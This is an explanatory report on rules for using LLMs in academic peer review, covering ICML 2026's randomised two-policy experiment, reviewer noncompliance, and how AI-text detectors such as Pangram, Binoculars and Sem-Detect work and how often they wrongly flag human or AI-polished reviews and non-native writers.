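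The rule should also require reviewers to reread the polished review, because LLMs sometimes add criticism while tidying the prose. ICML advised reviewers under its permissive policy to keep the polished text concise and check it for embellishments and hallucinations.

### Allowing more, with disclosure

Disclosure can give editors information about AI use that reviewers would hide under a ban. Kim and colleagues propose a form on which reviewers would describe their LLM use. A reviewer might write, for example, that an LLM helped check whether a particular theorem was correct, and an area chair could then decide how much weight to give that check. The Scholarly Kitchen guest post *Now is the time for AI in peer review* (2026) calls for editorial processes that make AI use visible and open to audit, much as publishers already handle conflicts of interest.

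ICLR and COLM, a conference on language models, required reviewers in 2026 to disclose all LLM use, "whether cosmetic or not". Springer Nature sorts uses by colour. Green covers polishing, translating or structuring a reviewer's comments. Amber covers uses in which AI contributes to the reasoning or critique, which reviewers may do if they verify the output, stay in control and disclose it. Red includes delegating the review to an LLM. The summary in *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) also expects reviewers to disclose AI use and remain responsible for an independent evaluation. The amber category gives reviewers a lot of freedom, but an editor would struggle to tell from a finished review whether the reviewer's AI use was amber or red.

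Breaches of a disclosure rule are as hard for organisers to detect as breaches of a ban. But penalising a reviewer for hiding AI use is easier to justify than penalising them for using a tool that half their colleagues use.

Whether reviewers disclose AI use will depend on what they lose by doing so. PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, tightened its rules in October 2026. It now labels a review with declared AI use an "AI-supported review", places it in the public domain, and leaves it off the reviewer's ORCID record, a public list of a researcher's work (Sansing, 2026, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*). A reviewer who doesn't disclose AI use keeps the credit unless staff investigate and find a violation.

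PREreview doesn't require reviewers to declare light copyediting with AI, because a label might prejudice readers against people who write in English as a second language. But it still requires a declaration from anyone who uses AI to clean up or translate all of their reviews, and many of these reviewers will also be writing in English as a second language. Sansing invites them to publish in a language they are comfortable with instead.

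Publishers have no shared standard for how reviewers may use AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, has a position statement on AI and authorship. In June 2026, The Scholarly Kitchen said that COPE and others across publishing were working on AI policy, and urged COPE to help turn the discussion into common rules. For now, a researcher who reviews for an Elsevier journal, a Springer Nature journal and NIH has to follow three different rules.

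### Two tracks at ICML 2026

ICML banned the use of LLMs in reviewing in 2025. To set the 2026 policy, its chairs surveyed 1,100 past reviewers, offering a choice between limited and broader use. Of the 150 who replied, several asked why a complete ban wasn't an option. The chairs added one in a second survey, which 74 of 500 people answered. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that any single policy would alienate a large part of the community.

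They also hoped that people would be more willing to follow a rule they had chosen. ICML required any reviewer whose own paper was under the conservative policy to be willing to review under it too, so that authors could not demand restraint only of others.

Policy A, the conservative policy, strictly prohibited using LLMs "in any stage of reviewing", except for inadvertent use. Policy B, the permissive one, allowed LLMs "to help understand the paper and related works, and polish reviews", but forbade "delegation of judgement and critique". ICML specified that this meant reviewers could not ask an LLM to assess the paper's quality or significance, identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest key points, an outline or questions for the authors, or write the review.

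ICML also suggested that reviewers could use an LLM while reading the paper, to explain the mathematics and find related work. They would then write the summary, strengths, weaknesses and overall judgement without it, and return to it only to polish the result.

Fewer people chose the ban in practice than had favored it in the surveys. Authors required it for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%), although about half of the second survey's respondents had said they would. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy, and 49.9% would accept either. ICML placed most of this last group under the ban, so 63% of all reviewers worked under it.

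Running two tracks takes more administration than running one, because organisers have to match papers to compatible reviewers, tell each reviewer which policy applies, and enforce both policies. ICML displayed the assigned policy on every paper, yet 9.7% of reviewers in the later survey said they weren't sure which policy had applied to them. Some may have forgotten after two months, or preferred not to say.

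### What the experiment found

ICML randomised papers and reviewers separately, without overriding anyone's stated requirements. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, it randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. Every reviewer of a moved paper was under the ban. The remaining papers could have reviewers under either policy, which weakened the contrast between the two groups.

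| Outcome | Moved to the conservative policy | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Mean rating by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and in area chairs' ratings were both clear and consistent with chance playing little part.

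ICML also randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. All of them would accept either policy, and all their papers allowed both. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups on the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, and reviews written under the permissive rule were 199 characters longer. Area chairs rated the two groups' reviews the same, which casts some doubt on the small quality advantage in the comparison of papers.

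These near-zero effects are effects of the rules, not of AI use itself, since many reviewers under the ban used LLMs and some under the permissive policy didn't. If a rule changes the behaviour of only some reviewers, it dilutes any effect of AI:

difference between the groups ≈ share of reviews in which the rule changed AI use × effect of AI use on a review

Kim and colleagues ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Among the randomised reviewers, it classed 48.2% of reviews under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy as human-written, a gap of about 13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores between the two policies ran from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing that interval by the 0.13 gap gives a range for the effect of AI use from about −0.5 to 0.5 points, and half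 a point is a lot on a six-point scale.

The survey suggests a larger gap of 69 percentage points, with 22.5% of conservative-policy reviewers and 91.5% of permissive-policy reviewers reporting that they used an LLM. Using that gap, the same calculation limits the effect to about 0.1 points either way. But the survey groups were not randomised, and people under a ban have a reason to deny breaking it. Both calculations also assume that the rule affected scores only by changing whether people used AI.

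Kim and colleagues argue that reviewers ignoring their assigned policy can't alone explain the near-zero effects, since Pangram detected a difference between the groups. That seems right, but the experiment could still have missed a moderate effect of AI use. For a venue choosing between these two rules, the effect of assigning a policy, even diluted by noncompliance, is more useful than the effect of AI use itself. With ICML's level of enforcement, switching rules would probably change the overall acceptance rate by no more than two or three percentage points.

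The area chairs' ratings are also limited, because an area chair can see whether a review is detailed, polite and well organised but usually hasn't checked the proofs or rerun the experiments. A confident false criticism may therefore earn a good rating. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that LLM-generated reviews might look better but be less accurate or useful. They suggest measuring accuracy, agreement with experts, and whether the reviews lead to better revisions and decisions.

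The researchers also standardised the ratings within each area chair to allow for differences in strictness. This makes the comparison fairer, but the ratings can't show whether reviews as a whole were good or bad. Area chairs also couldn't tell from a review whether the reviewer had leaked the paper or let an LLM decide what was wrong with it.

### How many reviewers broke the rules

In the survey, 165 of the 732 reviewers under the conservative policy (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) admitted at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade. About a quarter of the permissive group had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases, and 14.8% had used one to identify strengths or weaknesses. In addition, 40.7% had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention.

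Reviewers who had won ICML's top award for reviewing were overrepresented among the respondents, but reweighting for this barely changed the rates. The reweighting could not correct for other differences between the people who answered and the large majority who didn't.

Pangram's results point to wider use. It classed 52.2% of the reviews of conservative-policy papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for permissive-policy papers. Every reviewer of a conservative-policy paper was under the ban, so the first figure would have been close to 100% if everyone had complied and Pangram had made no mistakes. Detector error may explain some of the shortfall, and grammar checkers that the ban allowed may explain some too. Pangram classed 59.0% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had asked for the ban, compared with 47.4% among those who had merely accepted it. People may be more likely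 to follow a rule they chose, or people who dislike LLMs may be more likely to choose the ban.

Reviewers gave reasons besides workload for inappropriate or borderline AI use. Some were unsure of the rules, writing that it was "unclear if certain activity is allowed or should be allowed". One no longer felt they completely owned their review. Clearer examples would help reviewers who were unsure, but not those who knew the rules and ran out of time.

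Many reviewers did comply. Of the 609 non-users who gave a reason, 61.7% cited the policy. About 22% wanted to protect their independent judgement, a similar share distrusted LLMs' ability to do the work, and 11.8% saw reviewing as a job for human peers.

### A complete ban or broad permission

Kim and colleagues asked respondents whether their preferred policy would change if reviewers didn't fully comply with it. Of 723 who answered in their own words, 315 said it would stay the same and only 29 said it would change. The rest described a preference without saying whether it had changed. Many respondents thought any rule would be extremely hard to enforce, and the 29 whose preference would change drew opposite conclusions from this.

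Some of them wanted a complete ban. They argued that nothing less was defensible, because if organisers can't enforce the line between polishing and judging, people allowed to use LLMs for polishing will gradually start using them for judging. They accepted that some people would break the ban as long as it kept most people away from LLMs. Others wanted broad permission, because unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". They wanted organisers to judge the review without asking how the reviewer produced it.

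The disagreement depends partly on whether allowing light uses encourages heavier ones. The survey gives some support to the fear that it does. More than a third of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted uses such as drafting or finding weaknesses, while fewer than a quarter of those under the ban admitted any use. But most of the permissive group had asked for that policy, so they may already have been keener on LLMs, and reviewers under the ban had more reason to hide their use.

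Supporters of broad permission are right that a ban mainly restrains conscientious people, as the non-users' answers suggest. Broad permission works best for a venue that objects only to bad reviews, if area chairs have time to check them. It does nothing for authors who object to an LLM judging their work, however good the review. A ban does more for those authors, but it did not help them much at ICML. Where authors had specifically required the conservative policy, Pangram classed only 50.6% of the reviews they received as human-written.

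## How AI-text detectors work and how often they err on reviews

An organiser who suspects that a reviewer broke the rules on AI usually has only the finished review as evidence. AI-text detectors turn that text into a score or a label in one of two ways. Zero-shot detectors use an existing language model to measure how predictable the wording is, without training on examples of AI writing. Trained classifiers are trained on large collections of human and AI text to distinguish the two. The best-known zero-shot detectors are free and open, while the leading trained classifiers, Pangram and GPTZero, are commercial products.

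### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. After "The paper is well", a model might give "written" a probability of 60%, "motivated" 10% and "funded" 1%. The model writes by repeatedly picking from the more likely tokens, whereas people choose words to say what they mean and so pick unlikely ones more often.

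The simplest detector, log-likelihood, averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole text:

log-likelihood score = (1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

L is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave the token in position i after processing the earlier ones. In the example, "written" would contribute about −0.5 and "motivated" −2.3, while a token with a probability of one in 10,000 would contribute −9.2. The closer the average is to zero, the more predictable the text is and the more it looks like LLM output.

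Predictability also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this "the capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was predictable given the request, but a detector doesn't have the request, and "capybara" and "astrophysicist" hardly ever occur together. A plain measure of predictability would therefore class the text as human. Peer reviews probably have the same problem, since a review of a paper on an obscure method will contain unusual terms whoever writes it.

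Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare the text with other wordings that would have been possible in the same context. First, a model draws alternative tokens for every position, given the real text up to that point, and so builds up thousands of alternative versions. Then a model works out the log-probability of the real text and of each alternative. Finally, the detector calculates how far the real text stands above the alternatives:

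d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the real text, μ is the average for the alternatives and σ is their standard deviation. If the real text has a log-probability of −250, and the alternatives average −280 with a standard deviation of 10, the score is 3. In Bao and colleagues' tests, AI-written passages typically scored around 3 and human ones around 0. The comparison corrects for passages where any word would have been hard to predict. An older method, DetectGPT, made about a hundred slightly reworded copies of each passage and took 340 times as long.

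Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, uses two similar language models and takes a ratio:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p₂(v) × log p₁(v)

The numerator, the log-perplexity, is the log-likelihood score with its sign reversed, so it is high when the first model predicts the real text badly. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, is high when the first model badly predicts what the second model would have written at each position, with v running over every token in the vocabulary. An unusual subject tends to raise both. Human writing raises the numerator more than the denominator, because people write less like a language model than another language model does. Hans and colleagues count a text as AI-written if the ratio is below 0.901, and the capybara passage scored 0.73. On news, stories and student essays, Binoculars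 detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts and flagged 0.01% of human ones.

### Learning from pairs of human and AI texts

A trained classifier is a neural network that its developers adjust using many labelled examples until it predicts the labels well. It can easily learn a difference unrelated to who wrote the text. If all the human examples were film reviews and all the AI examples were essays, the network could score perfectly by detecting whether a text is about a film.

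Pangram's developers train their classifier on what they call synthetic mirrors. For each human text, they have an LLM write a close match, so that authorship is the main difference left to learn. They also use negative mining, which means finding examples that are hard to classify and training on those. GPTZero trains a neural network on large collections of human text and text from several LLMs, but doesn't disclose the details. Both companies have to keep retraining their detectors as new LLMs come out.

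The current generation of Pangram was developed from EditLens, a method that estimates how much an AI has edited a text. Its developers trained it on AI-edited texts to predict each text's distance from the human original. It estimates this distance for new texts without the original. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that a research version classifies text as human at scores below 0.16, edited from 0.16 to 0.63, and AI-generated above 0.63.

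The same paper reports that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" six times. An LLM that only tidies a reviewer's prose may still add these words, which a detector can pick up.

*MixDetect* (2026) distinguishes how much of a text AI changed (scope) from how heavily it changed those parts (intensity). In one test, a measure combining the two rose after AI editing in 99.5% of pairs. It was worse at ranking texts by how much polishing the researchers had requested. One version of the method had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

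A venue that lets reviewers use LLMs only for polishing needs to know whether the reviewer supplied the content. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sem-Detect* that EditLens may give similar scores to a human review that an LLM polished throughout and to a review whose content came from an LLM.

### Cut-offs, windows and labels

Most detectors give each text a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off for calling it AI-written. A stricter cut-off flags fewer honest reviews but misses more violations. Researchers usually choose an acceptable false positive rate, set the cut-off to achieve it on texts known to be human-written, and then measure how many AI-written texts the detector catches. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call the maximum acceptable rate a "policy cap" and recommend using it to compare products, because a score of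 0.8 means different things in different detectors.

Many evaluations instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A high AUROC can be misleading. In Duarte and colleagues' tests on peer reviews, a trained classifier called RADAR had an AUROC of 0.965, but with a cut-off that allowed one false positive per 1,000 human reviews, it caught only 15.3% of the AI-written ones.

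A cut-off that suits one kind of text may not suit another. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram best separated human from AI text at a cut-off of 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A conference that sets its own cut-off should therefore base it on its own reviews from before ChatGPT. That cut-off may still not suit current reviews, because reviewing styles and forms have changed.

Detectors usually split long texts into windows and score each one separately. Saha and colleagues used test reviews of about 350 words, most of which fitted into a single Pangram window. A full paper fills many windows, so organisers can wait until a large share of them look AI-written before suspecting the author. With a review, one wrongly scored window is normally enough to produce the wrong label. Even for papers, many flagged windows may be weaker evidence than they seem, because an author's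 style could cause the same mistake in every window.

GPTZero and Pangram both label text as "human", "mixed" or "AI". Under a no-LLM policy, either "mixed" or "AI" suggests a violation. If the policy allows LLMs only for polishing, "mixed" may describe permitted use, so only "AI" gives any reason for suspicion.

### A graded test with 50,156 reviews

The most useful evidence on reviews comes from Saha and colleagues, who tested five detectors on texts with known amounts of AI help. They started with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and two conferences on language technology, all from 2013 to 2017. They then used LLMs to produce reviews of the same papers at four levels of assistance.

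At the lowest level of human involvement, the LLM received the paper, the reviewing guidelines and a basic prompt. A more elaborate prompt added conferences' advice on how to review well, as a lazy reviewer might after looking up some tips. To expand notes into a review, the LLM also received the main points of a human review. For polishing, it received only the human review and instructions to preserve the meaning. The researchers discarded any polished review more than 25% longer than the original.

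An easy set used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with one prompt per level. A harder set covered 158 of the papers and used five other LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with at least four prompts per level. The total of 50,156 also includes 2,000 reviews that went through a tool that rewrites AI text to sound human. Such tools generally lower detection rates.

The table shows the percentage of reviews in the harder set that each detector flagged as AI. The last column shows the same percentage for the original human reviews. For Pangram and GPTZero, the researchers counted only the label "AI", which gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt. For the other three detectors, they chose a cut-off that flagged none of a separate sample of human reviews from NeurIPS 2013–2015.

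| Detector | Basic prompt | Elaborate prompt | Expanded notes | AI-polished | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0 | 99.3 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 95.8 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Log-likelihood | 46.0 | 40.9 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Under a polishing-only policy, Saha and colleagues count the first three columns of results as violations and the last two as legitimate.

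### Telling fully AI-written reviews from fully human ones

Pangram caught nearly all the reviews written entirely by LLMs and flagged no human ones. GPTZero caught almost as many but wrongly flagged 1% of the human reviews. Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the free detectors, caught about 70%. It had caught all the LLM reviews in the easy set, so it apparently does worse on newer LLMs, more varied prompts, or both.

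Pangram's false positive rate is low, but the test can't show that it is zero. The human reviews come from a public dataset that may have been part of Pangram's training data. The sample is also too small to measure very rare errors. Even if Pangram had checked all 3,499 human reviews without a mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.09% at 95% confidence. The company reports about one false positive in 10,000 human texts (0.01%).

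Jabarian and Imas also found Pangram the most accurate in an audit of four detectors. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres, including news, novels and product reviews, and had four LLMs write matching texts. At a cut-off of 0.5, the results were as follows.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
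| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

Pangram was the only detector in the audit that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing many more AI texts. It also did well at a cap of 0.01%, but the audit was too small to test a cap that strict, because one mistake among 1,992 passages would be a rate of 0.05%. Short texts were harder for all the commercial detectors, so a result on a two-line review deserves more caution than a result on a long one. The audit included no peer reviews and no human texts that an AI had edited.

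The RoBERTa detector in the last row shows how much detectors have improved. Its developers trained it on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and at this cut-off it labelled almost everything as AI-written. OpenAI released a classifier in early 2023 but withdrew it within months because it was so inaccurate. Failures from that period are good evidence about the tools of the time but weak evidence about Pangram in 2026, though people still cite them to argue that detectors don't work.

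Free detectors do much worse on reviews than the leading commercial ones. Yu, Luo and colleagues tested 18 free detectors in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025, later presented at ICLR 2026). Their dataset has 788,984 reviews, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that count includes human-written reviews or only AI-written ones. They set each detector's cut-off on some older reviews and tested it on others.

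Binoculars was generally the best of the 18 detectors. With a target of 1% false positives, it caught 45.2% of the reviews by GPT-4o, 77.0% of those by Claude and 85.5% of those by Gemini. With a target of 0.1%, it caught only 17.1% of GPT-4o's. None of the other detectors caught more than about 19% of any LLM's reviews, even at the 1% target. Some also exceeded that target, flagging up to 1.8% of human-written reviews. An earlier version of the study, *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2024), included proprietary detectors and found all of them limited too.

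Detection rates in Yu and colleagues' tests depended much more on the choice of LLM than on the prompt. Asking GPT-4o to play a "nitpicky" or "conservative" reviewer barely changed them.

Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025), in *Gen-Review*, were more optimistic about the same detector. They tested Binoculars on 81,850 reviews of ICLR papers that they had generated with ChatPDF, a tool that relies on GPT-4o, and concluded that software can so far detect LLM-written reviews. Differences in prompts and in how strictly each team limited false positives may explain the disagreement with Yu and colleagues. Binoculars caught only about 22% of reviews from the newer LLMs that Saha and colleagues tested, with a cut-off chosen to flag no human reviews. A detection rate therefore means little without the LLM, the kind of text and the false positive rate.

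The same caution applies to Pangram's current results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the newest models, and detection rates measured on them may not hold for their successors.

### Reviews that are partly human and partly AI

The best detectors do worse on the mixed texts that many venues allow. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' harder set "AI", and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. The researchers read the flagged reviews to check whether the LLM had added any technical content, and concluded that the flags were false positives.

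In one example, the human reviewer had written "The results is quite surprising, and analysis is quite thorough." The LLM changed this to "The findings are quite surprising, and the analysis is comprehensive." The opinion and the recommendation to accept the paper stayed the same. Pangram classed the original review as human and the polished one as AI.

An honest reviewer's risk of being flagged depends heavily on which LLM polished the review. Pangram flagged 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5, but 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3. GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 9.2% for Qwen 3. A reviewer has no way of knowing this, and venues that permit polishing usually don't say which LLM to use.

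Pangram's label also depends on how a review was polished. Saha and colleagues took 100 human reviews and accepted every suggestion from the writing assistant Grammarly. Pangram labelled 89 of them "human", 11 "mixed" and none "AI". When the researchers told an LLM to polish reviews in British English, with short sentences and no semicolons or em dashes, Pangram still labelled 2.4% "AI". It also labelled some machine-translated reviews "AI".

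Some of the prompts used to polish reviews in the main test asked the LLM to paraphrase, which arguably goes beyond polishing because it changes a review much more than fixing its grammar does. But several venues explicitly allow paraphrasing. Saha and colleagues quote the policy of EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference, which accepts LLMs for "paraphrasing, grammatical checks and proof-reading". A venue that allowed LLMs only to correct errors in the reviewer's own sentences would probably see fewer false positives.

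Pangram often labels a review "AI" rather than "mixed" when a person and an LLM both contributed to it. When an LLM expanded a human reviewer's notes, Pangram labeled 92.6% of the results "AI" and only 5.8% "mixed". It also gave the "AI" label to about 20% of reviews in which a careless polishing prompt had led the LLM to add content, although much of each review was still the reviewer's own. An "AI" label is therefore good evidence that an LLM wrote most of the wording, but not that the reviewer contributed nothing.

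Under a no-LLM policy, organisers who relied on Pangram would instead miss about three quarters of the polished reviews, because it labelled 74.7% of them "human". GPTZero labelled only 10.5% "human", so it is far better at catching polishing, but it is also more likely to flag reviewers who used no AI.

Jabarian and Imas describe detectors as good enough for real policies, while Saha and colleagues say that policies allowing AI only for polishing are currently unenforceable. Both claims can be right because they concern different tasks. Jabarian and Imas tested whether detectors can distinguish AI-written text from text a person wrote without AI, and the best ones can. Saha and colleagues also tested text that a person wrote and an AI reworded. On that text, every detector with a high detection rate made too many mistakes for a venue that wants to punish people.

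They do disagree on whether a very low cap on false positives protects people who use AI lightly. Jabarian and Imas suggest that it can, for example for people who use Grammarly, and the Grammarly result supports them. But an organisation normally sets the cap using purely human texts, and it may not hold for AI-polished ones. When Saha and colleagues set Fast-DetectGPT's cut-off to flag none of their sample of human reviews, it still flagged 4.6% of the polished ones. A venue could set the cut-off using polished reviews instead, but it would have to guess which LLMs its reviewers use and how they prompt them, and it would catch fewer real violations.

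### Giving the detector the manuscript

Detectors seem to have an advantage in peer review that they lack elsewhere, because the organisers have the paper, which would normally be most of the prompt for an AI-written review. That should help with the capybara problem, since a model that has processed a paper about capybaras will assign the word a higher probability.

Saha and colleagues gave the zero-shot detectors each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion before scoring the review. Detection rates improved, but false positives also rose. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate on basic-prompt reviews rose from 72.1% to 75.3%, while its false positive rate on polished reviews rose from 4.6% to 9.5%. Log-likelihood's detection rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8%, and its false positive rate from zero to 4.2%. Binoculars hardly changed. False positives probably rose because giving a detector the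 paper makes the paper's terms and topics predictable in any review, including one whose points a person chose.

Another approach is to have an LLM review the same paper and compare the suspect review with the result. Yu and colleagues' version, Anchor, converts both reviews into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and flags the suspect review if the two are similar enough. With a target of 0.1% false positives, Anchor caught 63.5% of GPT-4o's reviews, compared with 17.1% for Binoculars.

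At the same cut-off, Anchor flagged under 2% of human reviews after minimal, moderate or extensive AI editing, but 60.8% after the maximum amount. It flagged only 5.8% of reviews that GPT-4.1 had written from a summary of a human review's main points, without the paper. Yu and colleagues see this low rate as a strength, because the ideas still came from a person. But a venue that forbids reviewers from using AI to expand their notes would miss nearly all of those violations if it relied on Anchor.

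Saha and colleagues got worse results from a more elaborate version of the idea. For each paper, they generated 45 AI reviews, using three LLMs, three prompts and five runs of each, and trained a classifier on how similar a suspect review was to all 45. Similarity rose with AI help on average, but individual reviews' scores overlapped so much that the classifier wrongly flagged 4.0% to 8.2% of polished reviews, depending on how it measured similarity, and 2.0% to 4.0% of purely human ones. The cut-offs probably explain part of the contrast with Anchor. Yu and colleagues chose theirs to keep false positives rare, whereas this classifier picked the most likely level of AI help.

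If a paper obviously lacks a comparison with a standard method, a competent human and an LLM will both point that out, so similarity to an AI review can't show which of them made the criticism.

Saha and colleagues then trained a classifier on peer reviews alone, hoping that their narrow style would make the task easier. On reviews from LLMs in its training data, it caught 99.9% of those expanded from notes and flagged 1.4% of the polished ones. When they left Qwen 3 out of the training data, the classifier flagged 11.5% of Qwen's polished reviews. When they left out Llama 3.1, it missed between 8% and 14% of the violations. Similar errors are likely in practice, since some reviewers are likely to use LLMs released after the classifier was last trained.

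### Comparing claims instead of wording

Duarte and colleagues designed their detector, Sem-Detect, to identify where a review's ideas came from. It relies on the tendency of different LLMs to make the same points about a paper.

For each review it checks, Sem-Detect uses three AI reviews of the same paper that recommend the same score. An LLM splits all the reviews into single claims, and Sem-Detect keeps those that judge the paper, suggest an improvement or ask a question. It then finds the closest match for each claim among the AI reviews:

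sᵢ = the highest similarity between claim i and any claim in the AI reviews

average match = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ

Here n is the number of claims in the review. The average match had a median of about 0.73 for AI-written reviews and about 0.64 for human-written ones, and polishing the human reviews hardly changed their median. Sem-Detect combines this average with four other claim-based measures and four measures of wording, including the Fast-DetectGPT score, and classifies the review as human-written, LLM-refined or AI-written.

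Duarte and colleagues trained and tested Sem-Detect on more than 20,000 reviews of 800 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. It recognised 91.2% of the AI-written reviews and labelled only 0.66% of the human ones "AI". It also labelled fewer than 3.5% of the LLM-refined reviews "AI", which the paper presents as a main achievement. Pangram had about the same error rate on Saha and colleagues' polished reviews, although the two tests used different data. Sem-Detect also labelled 35.4% of purely human reviews "LLM-refined". A venue that allows polishing can ignore this error, but it would make the tool useless for enforcing a complete ban on AI use.

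Sem-Detect was much less sensitive to reviews from LLMs it hadn't been trained on, catching 67% of them, and 65% when the prompts were also new. It mostly erred on the side of caution by putting AI reviews in the refined category, and it rarely applied the "AI" label wrongly. Organisers can use it more cautiously by sending uncertain cases to a person. When Duarte and colleagues accepted only classifications made with at least 80% confidence, Sem-Detect handled 79% of the reviews and got 94.7% of those right.

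The method depends on LLMs continuing to make more predictable points than people do. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that better models may produce original criticisms indistinguishable from an expert's. Human reviewers could also become more like one another.

Sem-Detect and EditLens gave different results on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Nobody knows how AI was actually used in those reviews. EditLens classed 24% of them as AI-generated, 32% as refined and 44% as human, while Sem-Detect classed 5% as AI-generated, 61% as refined and 34% as human. Even when Sem-Detect placed a review at either extreme, AI-generated or human, EditLens agreed only about 70% of the time.

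## Which honest writers detectors wrongly flag

A detector with a low average error rate can still wrongly flag one group of writers much more often than others. Researchers have most closely studied people who write in English as a second language, after an early experiment found that detectors wrongly flagged their writing far more often than other people's.

### English-test essays in 2023

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors were Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and one from OpenAI. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so no chatbot had written them. For comparison, the researchers also tested 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

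On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them.

The researchers blamed limited vocabulary. People who know few English words tend to use common ones in simple sentences, which are easy for a language model to predict. Such text has low perplexity, which many detectors at the time treated as a sign of AI. The 18 TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

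Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the essays' vocabulary. When ChatGPT revised the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate rose to 56.7%.

The result may extend to scientific writing. Among 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, all submitted before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had slightly but significantly lower perplexity. This difference doesn't show how often a detector would have flagged those abstracts.

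The experiment was small, and the two groups of writers differed in age, country and task as well as first language. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already old. The study is good evidence that a detector can be badly biased, but not of how biased the 2026 versions are.

### Newer detectors and unaided writing

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (*Different Time, Different Language*, 2026) ran the same essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector whose maker gave them access. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. That rate is much lower than 61%, but it is still a serious bias. Perplexity no longer explains the bias, since Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the essays were.

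The same researchers, from Charles University and the University of Oslo, found no consistent bias in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 essays by non-native writers and 1 of 100 by native schoolchildren. The non-native essays were harder for a language model to predict. A small vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so, and Czech has many word endings to get wrong. By the same logic, a detector based on predictability may be most likely to flag a reviewer who writes simple, correct English, and less likely to flag one who makes many mistakes.

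*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports the most reassuring result for GPTZero and Pangram. The researchers, to whom GPTZero gave free access, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. In the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had submitted English-test scores.

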